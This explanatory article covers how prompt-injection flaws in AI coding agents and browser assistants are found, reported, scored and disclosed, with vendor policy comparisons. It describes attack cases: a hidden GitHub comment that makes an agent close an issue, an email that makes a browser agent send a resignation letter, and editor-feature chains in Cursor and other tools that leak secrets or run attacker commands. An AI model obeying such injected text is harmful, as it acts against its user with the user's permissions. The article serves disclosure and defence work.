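# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI coding and assistant tools, and using discovered attacks to train automated red-teamers

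## What counts as a flaw in an AI tool, and what happens after one is found

An AI tool is a product that lets a language model read content and act for a user. Examples include browser agents, office assistants, and coding agents, which edit and run programs. All of them read large amounts of text that their users did not write. The model receives that text in the same stream as its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. A prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The injection is indirect when it sits in content the tool reads, such as a web page or an email.

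Anyone who discovers that such text can manipulate a tool has to decide whom to tell, and when. People in software security have been making that decision for decades, and the vendors of AI tools (the companies that make the tools or the models inside them) have adopted some of their practices. Vendors have also found that, unlike with ordinary software, they can use a successful attack to train the tool itself and models that search for further attacks.

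### A harmless example

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise an issue on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. An issue is a public bug report or feature request that anyone with an account can file. This one describes a display bug, but it also includes an HTML comment, which GitHub stores without showing it on the page. The comment contains an instruction for any AI agent to close a different issue, an old request about colours. The agent writes its summary and closes the old request. The stranger who filed the issue had no right to close that request, but the agent could close it because it was running with the developer's permissions. The attack does no damage, since the developer can reopen the request with one click.

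Real instructions of this kind exist but are rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to code) for text that the site hides from human readers. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that a project's maintainers run to sort issues or check code, and the most common goal was to steal the agent's secrets, such as access tokens. The count excludes instructions in plain view.

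The same search found 1,519 hidden notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Wording alone therefore cannot identify an attack, so Nakibly and Babo define one by its victim. Under this definition, an outsider who tells a project's agent to skip a security check is attacking it, while the project can tell the same agent to skip an issue as part of configuring it.

### Model, harness and permissions

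The coding agent in the example has a model, a harness and a set of permissions, and each could explain what went wrong. The model produces text, including requests to run commands. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It fetches the issue, passes it to the model, checks the model's requests and carries them out. The permissions determine what the developer's credentials allow.

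One can blame the model for following an instruction, in the material it was given to work on, that conflicted with the developer's task. Another model might have ignored that instruction. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five models, the attacks succeeded against one of them, a small, fast model, in 19 per cent of cases. A vendor who accepts this diagnosis will switch to a stronger model or retrain the current one.

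One can equally blame the harness. It gave the model a comment that the developer could not see, and it gave a stranger's text the same standing as the developer's request. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) places a large share of practical attack surfaces in this layer, because the harness is where outside input becomes action. *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents in automated software pipelines, documents a workflow that pastes the text of a pull request into the agent's prompt without cleaning it. If the harness is at fault, the incident is a software bug and can be fixed in software. In the replay, none of the five models carried out an attack once HTML comments were stripped out. But stripping them also removes the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents, and it does not block instructions in plain view.

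Another possibility is that the code worked as intended and the default was bad. The agent needed only read permission to write a summary, but it could also close issues, and no setting made it ask first. *GitInject* describes a comparable case, in which any commenter could invoke a project's agent and the direct fix was a setting that restricts the trigger to members and owners. That setting would not have helped here, because the developer started the agent personally, but a read-only default would have kept the agent from closing issues.

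Even a careful default stops helping if the developer sometimes wants the agent to close issues. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that fixed permissions do not distinguish an action the developer requested from one that malicious content triggered. Hardy described this problem in 1988, using the term "confused deputy" for a program that serves two masters and cannot keep their authority separate. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents, where one master is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever document the agent last retrieved.

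Whether a bad setting counts against the vendor depends on who chose it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, distinguishes a product from its instances, or individual installations. CERT/CC explains in *Products and Instances* that an insecure permission setting can make one instance vulnerable even if the product is sound. But if the vendor ships an agent with write access switched on, every new installation has the problem, and it is hard to call that the customer's misconfiguration.

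### Flaws, vulnerabilities and CVEs

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what the developer has found. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An agent that deletes the wrong file has a flaw even if no attacker is involved. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a security boundary. The stranger exploited one to close an issue that only the project's own people may close, and that closing is an incident.

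Definitions of a vulnerability differ in borderline cases. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, lists configuration and design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities, so a poorly designed harness and an overly permissive default could both qualify. There is less agreement on whether the model itself can have a vulnerability, and the disagreement is sharpest over CVEs, the public identifiers that let vendors, users and security software refer to the same vulnerability by the same number. According to CVE Board minutes, the board's AI working group thinks most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA goes further, arguing that a model's susceptibility to adversarial input is a statistical behaviour and so falls outside the CVE definition of a vulnerability. It compares the model to a database that executes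 a hostile query, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent than database injection. A database query has a formal grammar, so an application can neutralise hostile input exactly, but it has no equivalent way to remove every instruction from a stranger's English text that it must show the model. Prompt injections still receive CVEs when they affect a product with version numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists one in the development platform GitLab, with the affected versions and a credit to the researcher who reported it.

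### Full disclosure, no disclosure and coordinated disclosure

The developer now knows something about the agent that its vendor does not. One option is full disclosure, which here means posting the issue text and the whole story the same afternoon. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, supporters believe this lets users see the full impact, protect themselves and demand action from the vendor, and lets other researchers confirm the finding. But until there is a fix, any GitHub user can copy the working text, substitute a more harmful command and file it in a hundred projects, and people who missed the post won't know to protect themselves.

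The developer could also tell nobody, perhaps under a non-disclosure agreement with a vendor that fears bad press, and hope that attackers do not find the weakness on their own. CERT/CC admits that it is hard to get data on how well this works, since the vulnerabilities stay hidden, but warns that what one person can find, someone else can find too. Meanwhile, users who don't know about the weakness keep granting the agent write access.

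Research at Carnegie Mellon found neither extreme socially optimal, according to CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, and the centre recommends coordinated disclosure: telling the vendor privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of silence in between is the embargo. In the ideal sequence that CERT/CC sets out:

- The developer reports the issue text to the vendor, which reproduces the effect and acknowledges the report.
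- The vendor gives a date for the fix. The developer agrees to publish on the same day, and may test the fix beforehand.
- Each side drafts an advisory, a public notice of the problem and its remedy, and shows it to the other. One of them obtains a CVE identifier.
- Both publish. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

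Some vendors assign CVE identifiers themselves. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the scope of such a vendor is often its own products, so the company responsible for a flaw may be the first to decide whether the flaw gets an identifier.

In a limited disclosure, the advisory omits the proof of concept, a working example of the attack, but tells users enough to protect themselves. The parties don't always follow the planned sequence. Embargoes leak more easily the longer they last and the more parties they involve, and CERT/CC notes in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that the case may end in full disclosure if reporter and vendor cannot agree on a date. That possibility gives the reporter some leverage. Many people call this practice "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC avoids the name because vendors think it irresponsible to publish without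 a patch, while finders think it irresponsible to patch slowly.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that 36 per cent of the 264 AI vendors it examined had no disclosure policy. To attract reports, a vendor may run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for findings within a stated scope. It may also offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research that follows its rules. Researchers have reason to want that promise because, as Nakibly and Babo remark, a successful probe looks exactly like an attack to its victim. Six of the 43 attacks on GitHub sent data to services that researchers favour for proving that an attack ran.

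All of this assumes that a vendor can repair the product, but an AI tool may have several vendors who might be responsible, or none. In the GitHub example, the model, the harness and the settings could come from three different organisations. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Nobody owned the method, and telling its inventors would not have fixed any product.

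### Red-teaming, by hand and by machine

Vendors also look for flaws themselves by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. This is difficult for AI tools because an instruction can come from many places and be phrased in many ways. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as possible sources of instructions for the agent in its Atlas browser. People who write attacks one at a time can test few of the possible combinations of source and phrasing.

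OpenAI therefore built an automated red-teamer, a system that searches for attacks without a person writing each one. An attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a trace of how the target, here the browser agent, would reason and act on reading it. The attacker model uses the trace to revise its draft, and repeats this process several times. OpenAI says the system found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, but gives no figures.

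Training the attacker model and training the target are separate operations with opposite aims. In the GitHub example, the attacker model would write issue texts and the coding agent would be the target. A vendor can train the attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that they become more frequent. This does not make the coding agent any harder to fool. To do that, the vendor has to train the agent on the attacks so that it learns to write the summary and leave other issues alone. This is called adversarial training, and a target that trains alongside its attacker is called the defender.

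The usual measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), which can be calculated per attempt or per test case, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose testers try five injections on each of 20 test issues. If 30 of the 100 attempts succeed, the ASR is 30 per cent of attempts. If those 30 successes fall on 12 of the 20 issues, the ASR is 60 per cent of test cases. An agent can also get a misleadingly low score by memorising the attacks in its training, so careful testers reserve some attacks for testing only.

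### A report or a training example

A vendor can use the developer's finding in two ways, and it can do both. It can treat the finding as a report, change the harness or the default settings, and then publish an advisory. It can also turn the finding into a training example, made up of the request, the hostile issue and a standard for the right response, and use it to train a new version of the model.

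In its post on Atlas, OpenAI describes an attack that its own automated red-teamer found. The red-teamer produced an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent's defences, and its wider red-teaming effort produced a retrained model that it released to all Atlas users. Because no outside reporter took part in the discovery, OpenAI had no one to negotiate a publication date with. It chose to describe the attack afterwards, along with advice on limiting the agent's access to logged-in accounts.

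The two routes can conflict. An advisory informs attackers as well as users. Training privately on the attack gives attackers no example to copy, but users do not learn that they were exposed or that they should check what the agent did last month. Makers of other agents with the same weakness do not learn of it either, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

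The conflict over disclosure is harder to settle when a vendor retrains its model than when it fixes the software. Once a harness strips hidden comments, attackers gain little from reading about one that used to work. A retrained model is only less likely to comply, and OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved". Attackers may still be able to reword a published attack and use it, so a vendor that has only retrained its model has a legitimate reason to withhold the attack. Its users have an equally good reason to want the information, since they bear the remaining risk and can reduce it by granting the agent fewer permissions.

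## Where a report goes and what vendors accept

The developer in the GitHub example, whose coding agent closed an issue on a stranger's instruction, first has to find out where to report it to the vendor. Many companies publish this information in security.txt, a short file on their website. Anthropic's file links to its disclosure policy and a submission form on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. Vendors without the file may have a page on HackerOne or its competitor Bugcrowd, or just an email address.

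A large vendor can have several addresses for reports. Anthropic takes security vulnerabilities through its HackerOne form but wants jailbreaks sent elsewhere. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it break its maker's rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one email address for jailbreaks, and its May 2026 bug bounty policy gives another. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a separate form for jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests and draw out information about biological threats. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around Anthropic's models, but researchers must apply to join. The HackerOne form is the closest fit for a coding agent that followed a stranger's instructions, though these pages don't mention that case.

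Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel applied to their finding. Even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

The model and the harness may also come from different companies. Piao and colleagues recommend that a company building on another company's model either forward relevant reports to the model's maker or tell researchers which AI services it depends on and where to report problems with them. Anthropic instead asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to send a separate report to each company.

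### What the reporter has to supply

Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, a report should include at least the vulnerability's type, severity and location, a summary with technical details, the steps to reproduce it, a proof of concept, any likely impact and any recommended fix. Each report should cover one vulnerability and mention any plan to publish.

The steps to reproduce are the hard part of a report on an AI tool. With ordinary software, the vendor can install the stated version and repeat the steps. An AI tool may obey a hidden comment one day and ignore it the next, either because the model's output varies from run to run or because the vendor has changed the hosted model without a visible version number. *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024) describes the experience of CERT/CC staff with such cases. Piao and colleagues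 cite it to support their point that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic behaviour, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

Vendors therefore want to know exactly what the reporter was using. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, which can determine what law applies. The same Claude model may run on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product, such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most forms record only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

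### One report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Reporters struggle to find the channels and to learn what happens after they submit. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
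- Systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways.
- Forms collect different information. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has four required fields, Anthropic's has five, and the one at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients call this critical for setting priorities.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on, so the reporter has to notify everyone affected.
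- Few systems explain what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess or send, such as sexual images of children.

Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a single open-source form. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, from which it takes the principle that every kind of flaw is in scope. Piao and colleagues cite that paper among calls for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and relays to carry reports along the supply chain.

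The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up guidance on the proper authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report and the questions that follow. The developer in the GitHub example would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and so would file a vulnerability report. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

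FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter named. The reporter can just download the file, or have FLARE-AI send the report to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI sends reports through direct software connections or by email, and by default keeps no copy on its servers.

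Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the form increases reporting or speeds up the handling of reports. At most, the form solves the problem of getting reports to recipients, since each recipient still applies its own rules about what to accept.

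### The scope check at 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues give the broadest account of those rules. They took 264 companies from nine product categories used by the research firm Gartner, including AI code assistants, and looked for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through web searches. They then sorted the policies' passages about AI by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816). The study follows policy changes up to August 2025.

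They found no channel at 96 companies, the 36 per cent already mentioned. Forty per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies offered only a contact address. Just 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues sort all 264 into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17 per cent) address AI reports in some way. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, publish detailed guidance. Another 29 add AI products or attacks to their ordinary rules, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, direct AI issues to an unpaid side channel.
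- Silent vendors (115, or 44 per cent) have a channel but have not updated their rules to cover AI vulnerabilities.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39 per cent) are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

The counts are slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse total 53 with a stated position on AI, but only 48 vendors have policies that mention it.

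The study's best-known percentages, which show which problems vendors accept, are based on small numbers. Each percentage is a share of the times policies mention a problem, so a vendor that never mentions prompt injection does not affect the figure for it.

| Problem mentioned in a policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
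| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17 per cent for hallucination, but the correct figure is the 14 per cent in its main text, or one in seven. The 71 per cent for prompt injection is easy to misread as a share of the industry. It represents ten acceptances, so at most ten of the 264 vendors, fewer than 4 per cent, had promised in writing to consider a prompt injection.

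A silent vendor may still fix a flaw. Piao and colleagues list Cursor among the silent vendors, but note that it has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent. Someone with a similar finding could reasonably report it to Cursor, though without knowing beforehand whether Cursor would treat it as a vulnerability.

Cursor and GitHub are the study's clearest examples among coding tools. The study counts a vendor that makes both a foundation model and a code assistant only as a model provider, so its code-assistant category leaves out the large AI companies' coding agents. GitHub, which makes Copilot, excluded some AI issues, saying it accepted the low risk "as a security/usability trade-off".

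### Vendors' rules in 2026

The study's description of OpenAI is already out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Third-party prompt injection is in scope if the attacker's text can hijack a user's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

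The developer's finding would meet the first part of that test, since a stranger's text took over the agent. It might not meet the harm requirement, because the attack did no damage. To make a stronger case, the developer would have to show, using only test data, that the same method could expose something important, such as an access token.

The 50 per cent threshold saves OpenAI from having to investigate one-off behaviour that its staff cannot observe, and it gives them a way to check a fix. But it measures how reliably an injection works, which does not show much about how dangerous it is. An injection that works one time in five falls well below the threshold, yet an attacker who puts it where 1,000 agents will read it can expect about 200 successes. OpenAI also does not specify a number of trials in its announcement, which matters for borderline cases. In ten attempts, an injection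 with a true success rate of 40 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of meeting the threshold, while one with a true rate of 60 per cent has about a 17 per cent chance of missing it.

Passing this test does not guarantee a CVE. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. It applies only to vulnerabilities discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so it appears not to cover attacks that the company's own automated red-teamer finds.

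Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 does not mention prompt injection. The programme covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, and excludes issues related to "model content and responses". A hijacked agent could fall into either category, because the model produced the bad request and the harness carried it out. A report has the best chance of being accepted if it describes the effect, such as a command running without the user's permission, and includes the working proof of concept that Anthropic requires.

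Anthropic also makes exceptions for Claude Code, its coding agent. It is working on a general fix for bypasses of the prompt that asks users to approve commands. It still welcomes reports of these bypasses, but will probably close them as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Users can put Claude Code into a mode that lets it edit files without asking. If other software on the machine then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility and does not accept it as a vulnerability.

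Google has long sorted AI reports by scenario. In its first table of rules, Google (2023) accepted attacks that extract the exact weights or architecture of a confidential model, and rejected attacks that extract them inexactly or from a model that is not confidential. Longpre and colleagues examined Google's AI reporting form in January 2026 and found four categories of prompt attack. Three were in scope, and Google sent reports of the fourth, content violations, to other channels.

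Microsoft's rules are among the most detailed. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had updated its AI rules more often than any other vendor they studied, mostly to refine rewards and their criteria. Its separate severity table for AI systems includes an entry for inputs that lead a model to a deterministic but highly unexpected output, which suggests that Microsoft, like OpenAI, considers whether an effect can be repeated.

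### Whether an unwanted output is a security bug

Vendors have good reasons not to treat every output a model should not have produced as a security bug. A language model can produce any number of wrong or offensive sentences, and a security team that opened a case for each would have no time to investigate data theft. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Axios that all deployed models were widely recognised to be "jailbreakable to some extent" (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024). A vendor may therefore learn little from a report that someone has jailbroken a model.

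A jailbreak may also harm only the person who caused it. Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. When OpenAI started its first bounty in 2023, it argued, as TechTarget reported, that model safety issues were a poor fit because they were not individual, discrete bugs. Retraining a model does not let an engineer close a report the way correcting a faulty line of code does.

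These arguments work best for jailbreaks and hallucinations, and are much weaker when an outsider uses the model against its user. If a hidden comment causes an agent to send a developer's password to a stranger, the harm is the same as if the fault had been in a database query. Piao and colleagues argue that a vendor should pay to fix a leak of sensitive user data whether the cause is a database injection or a prompt injection. Vendors mostly seem to agree when a report describes the effect. In the study, every mention of data access and authorisation was in scope, while problems named after an AI technique were in scope less often.

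A rule based on effects would classify the GitHub case as a security issue, no matter how trivial the damage. It would not cover a user who gets the same agent to write a rude poem, because that user gains no access to anything.

According to Axios, Anthropic's 2024 programme would not have accepted a flaw that only showed a model could produce credit card information in one specific, non-repeatable instance. The number could be someone's leaked data or a plausible invention, and a vendor that cannot repeat the output may be unable to tell which. Requiring repeatability makes sense for deciding whom to pay, but it is a poor reason to ignore a report, because only the vendor can check its logs for the number.

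Accepting only security problems also excludes much of what the public complains about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only about 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of these problems as vulnerabilities. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates visible harms relative to thefts that attract little attention. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track offensive answers through separate safety channels. They do not ask for bounties on them. This approach seems right, provided that someone reads the reports.

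### Severity and payment

After accepting a report, the vendor rates its severity, and the rating usually determines the reward. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public information on rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for ordinary software. Of the other 13, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the 13 paid more for an AI vulnerability than its top reward for an ordinary one.

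Some vendors explain how they calculate payouts. Google assesses both the impact of an attack and its probability. Meta lists reasons to reduce a payout, such as the attacker gaining only limited internal access. For the GitHub finding, the low impact of closing one issue would lower the developer's payout, but the ease of filing a public issue would raise it.

Under its policy, Anthropic may choose to pay a $100 bounty for a report that leads only to a documentation change. It pays only the first person to report a vulnerability, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That last rule could matter a lot for prompt injection, because a vendor might trace dozens of different attacks to the model's inability to separate instructions from content.

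OpenAI's announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty gives no reward amounts. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a digest of a news report, puts the maximum at $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible issues with clear recommended steps or mitigations. Proposing a mitigation is hard for an outsider, who can see that the agent obeyed a comment but usually cannot tell whether the vendor should retrain the model, change the harness or restrict the permissions.

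Researchers can sometimes get paid by someone other than the vendor. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, lists other companies' products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Atlas. It pays $2,500 to $7,500 for findings that allow unauthorised changes to data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for those that allow unauthorised execution of commands or code. The closed issue would probably count as a change to data. Someone who finds a flaw in Cursor could therefore be paid regardless of Cursor's own rules, but 0DIN cannot fix the flaw, so the vendor still has to.

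### Legal protection

A researcher who tests an AI tool may break the vendor's terms of service or collect data that the tool should have protected, and not every vendor offers safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67 per cent of policies that mention AI and in 18 per cent of those that don't.

Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy, if the reporter makes no threats and does not demand payment for disclosure. Anthropic alone decides whether the reporter acted in good faith. It does not promise to keep the researcher's account open, which is a practical worry for someone whose tests resemble attacks. It is also unclear how far the legal promise protects research on jailbreaks, since Anthropic invites reports of them by email but excludes them from the bounty. OpenAI was more explicit in a 2024 version of its Bugcrowd rules,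 under which it would not normally pay for model issues but extended safe harbor to research on them that followed its policy.

HackerOne tried to standardise such promises in January 2026 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. CyberScoop compares the scheme with the US Justice Department's 2022 announcement that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy covers criminal cases, so researchers still need companies to promise not to bring civil claims.

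Prompt injection often involves a third party whose service hosts the hostile text. HackerOne's safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. OpenAI requires anyone testing risks in MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, to obey the terms of the other services involved. In the GitHub example, the agent's maker can permit an attack on its own product, but it cannot give permission for GitHub or for the project where the hostile issue is posted. The developer can reduce the risk by repeating the test in a private repository with two of their own accounts, which also fits Anthropic's rule against attacks that compromise other people's accounts.

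## The private period between report and publication

When a vendor accepts the developer's report, it asks the developer to keep the vulnerability private while it works on a fix. This embargo helps the coding agent's users only if the fix arrives before an attacker finds the same vulnerability or someone accidentally reveals the details. Maintainers of widely used software say that both have become more likely since people started using AI to search for bugs.

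### From acknowledgement to publication

The vendor first acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the effect. Escandor-O'Keefe's *Inside Fastly* describes an example from Fastly, a company that delivers other firms' websites from its own servers. In November 2021, a researcher reported that H2O, an open-source web server Fastly helps develop, could send pieces of its memory to a machine controlled by an attacker. Fastly's team aims to reproduce any report within five business days. After the team reproduced this one, Fastly's engineers wrote a fix and put it in a test environment within a day. They finished the rollout a week after assessing the report, compared with the 30 days CISA recommends.

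The coding agent's vendor might need longer. It has to replay the hostile issue many times because the agent's behaviour varies. If the vendor decides to strip HTML comments, it also has to find out how many projects use them for hidden notes to their own agents. Meanwhile, it can reserve a CVE identifier, whose public entry stays empty until the details are published.

The fixed version, the advisory and the finder's own account then come out close together. The vendor should not release the fix long before the advisory, because the fix reveals the flaw. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* points out that attackers routinely compare a patched program with the old one within hours of a release. If the advisory comes a week later, attackers have a week's head start on users.

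### Deadlines

A deadline determines when a flaw is made public if the vendor hasn't fixed it. CERT/CC's policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, which it describes as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has the best-known limit, 90 days. Under its 2021 rules, if the vendor fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the update. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

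Open-source projects also limit how long a report stays private. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, works to a maximum of 90 days. The Openwall mailing lists, which open-source developers use to warn one another of flaws, allow at most 14 days. The shorter limit is workable because people on these lists mostly need time to package and test a fix, while a vendor who has just learned of a flaw still has to write the fix.

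These periods depend on a fix having a date, as a change to the harness does. If the vendor retrains the model instead, the new version will obey the hostile issue less often, but the flaw will have no definite end date. The finder and vendor then have to agree on what to wait for, perhaps a measured attack success rate or the release of the next model.

### Two flaws in Cursor

The code editor Cursor received two reports nine days apart in July 2025 about how it handles MCP connections to outside tools and data. The dates and scores below come from *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, an explainer by the security company Tenable.

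| | CurXecute | MCPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Aim Security | Check Point Research |
| Reported to Cursor | 7 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Made public | 1 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
| Days in private | 25 | 20 |
| CVSS score | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Fixed in version | 1.3.9 | 1.3 |

CurXecute began with a prompt injection. In Aim Security's example, the user had connected Cursor to the chat service Slack, and an attacker posted a message there. When the agent read the message, it added the attacker's command to the file that listed the user's MCP connections. Cursor normally showed users an edit and let them reject it, but this edit took effect before the user could do so, and Cursor ran the command at once.

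MCPoison works without fooling the model. A shared project can include its own MCP settings, which Cursor asks the user to approve. Cursor tied that approval to the connection's name and did not check whether the connection's settings had changed. Someone who could edit the project could get a harmless entry approved, later replace it with a malicious command, and have Cursor run the command silently on a colleague's machine.

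Both cases finished in less than a third of the usual 90 days, probably partly because the faults were in ordinary software with version numbers. Cursor could correct each fault, name the corrected version and tell users to update. Neither fix required the model to get better at recognising a hostile message.

Tenable says no one exploited the flaws before publication and cites the private reports as evidence. This evidence is weak because the reports show only that two firms kept quiet, and an attacker who had found the same thing would have kept quiet too. The two firms had reached the same part of Cursor within nine days of each other, so a third party may well have been looking there.

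### One weakness in many products

Cursor could agree each date with a single finder. Coordination is much harder when the same weakness affects products from many companies, as Ari Marzouk found in six months of research, published in December 2025 as IDEsaster. According to The Hacker News (2025), he reported more than 30 flaws in AI-powered code editors and their extensions, 24 of which had received CVE identifiers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* adds Google's and Anthropic's coding agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, and reports that every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable.

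The products have this in common because most of them add an agent to an existing editor. Code editors have long had features that act on the contents of a file. Some fetch a web address that a file mentions, to check the file's format, and many read a settings file that names a program to run. These features cause little trouble when a person does the editing, since that person has no reason to attack their own machine. But once an outsider's text can steer an agent, the agent can write a secret into a web address that the editor then fetches, which sends the secret out, or change the settings so that the editor starts the attacker's program. The agent needs only permission to edit files, which it already has. Marzouk argues that vendors wrongly treated the old features as safe because they had been there for years.

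An attack that relies on the underlying editor will often work in every product built on that editor. Marzouk told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several of his attack chains worked on all the products he tested. It is also unclear who should fix the fault. The editor's maker can say the feature works as designed, while the makers of the agents can each block their agent from touching certain files, but at different times and with different gaps in protection.

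If several vendors share a vulnerability and one of them fixes and explains it, attackers also learn from the explanation how to approach the others. Multi-party coordination is meant to prevent this. The finder, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, privately tells every affected vendor, and they all try to agree on one release date.

The slowest vendor can then delay all the others. If they wait for it, users of their products go without a fix that already exists, and more people have to keep the secret for longer. Suppose that each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any week. The risk of a leak is about 8 per cent if two organisations keep the secret for four weeks, and about 70 per cent if ten keep it for twelve weeks. If the finder sets a firm publication date instead, the flaw becomes public before the slow vendor's users have a fix.

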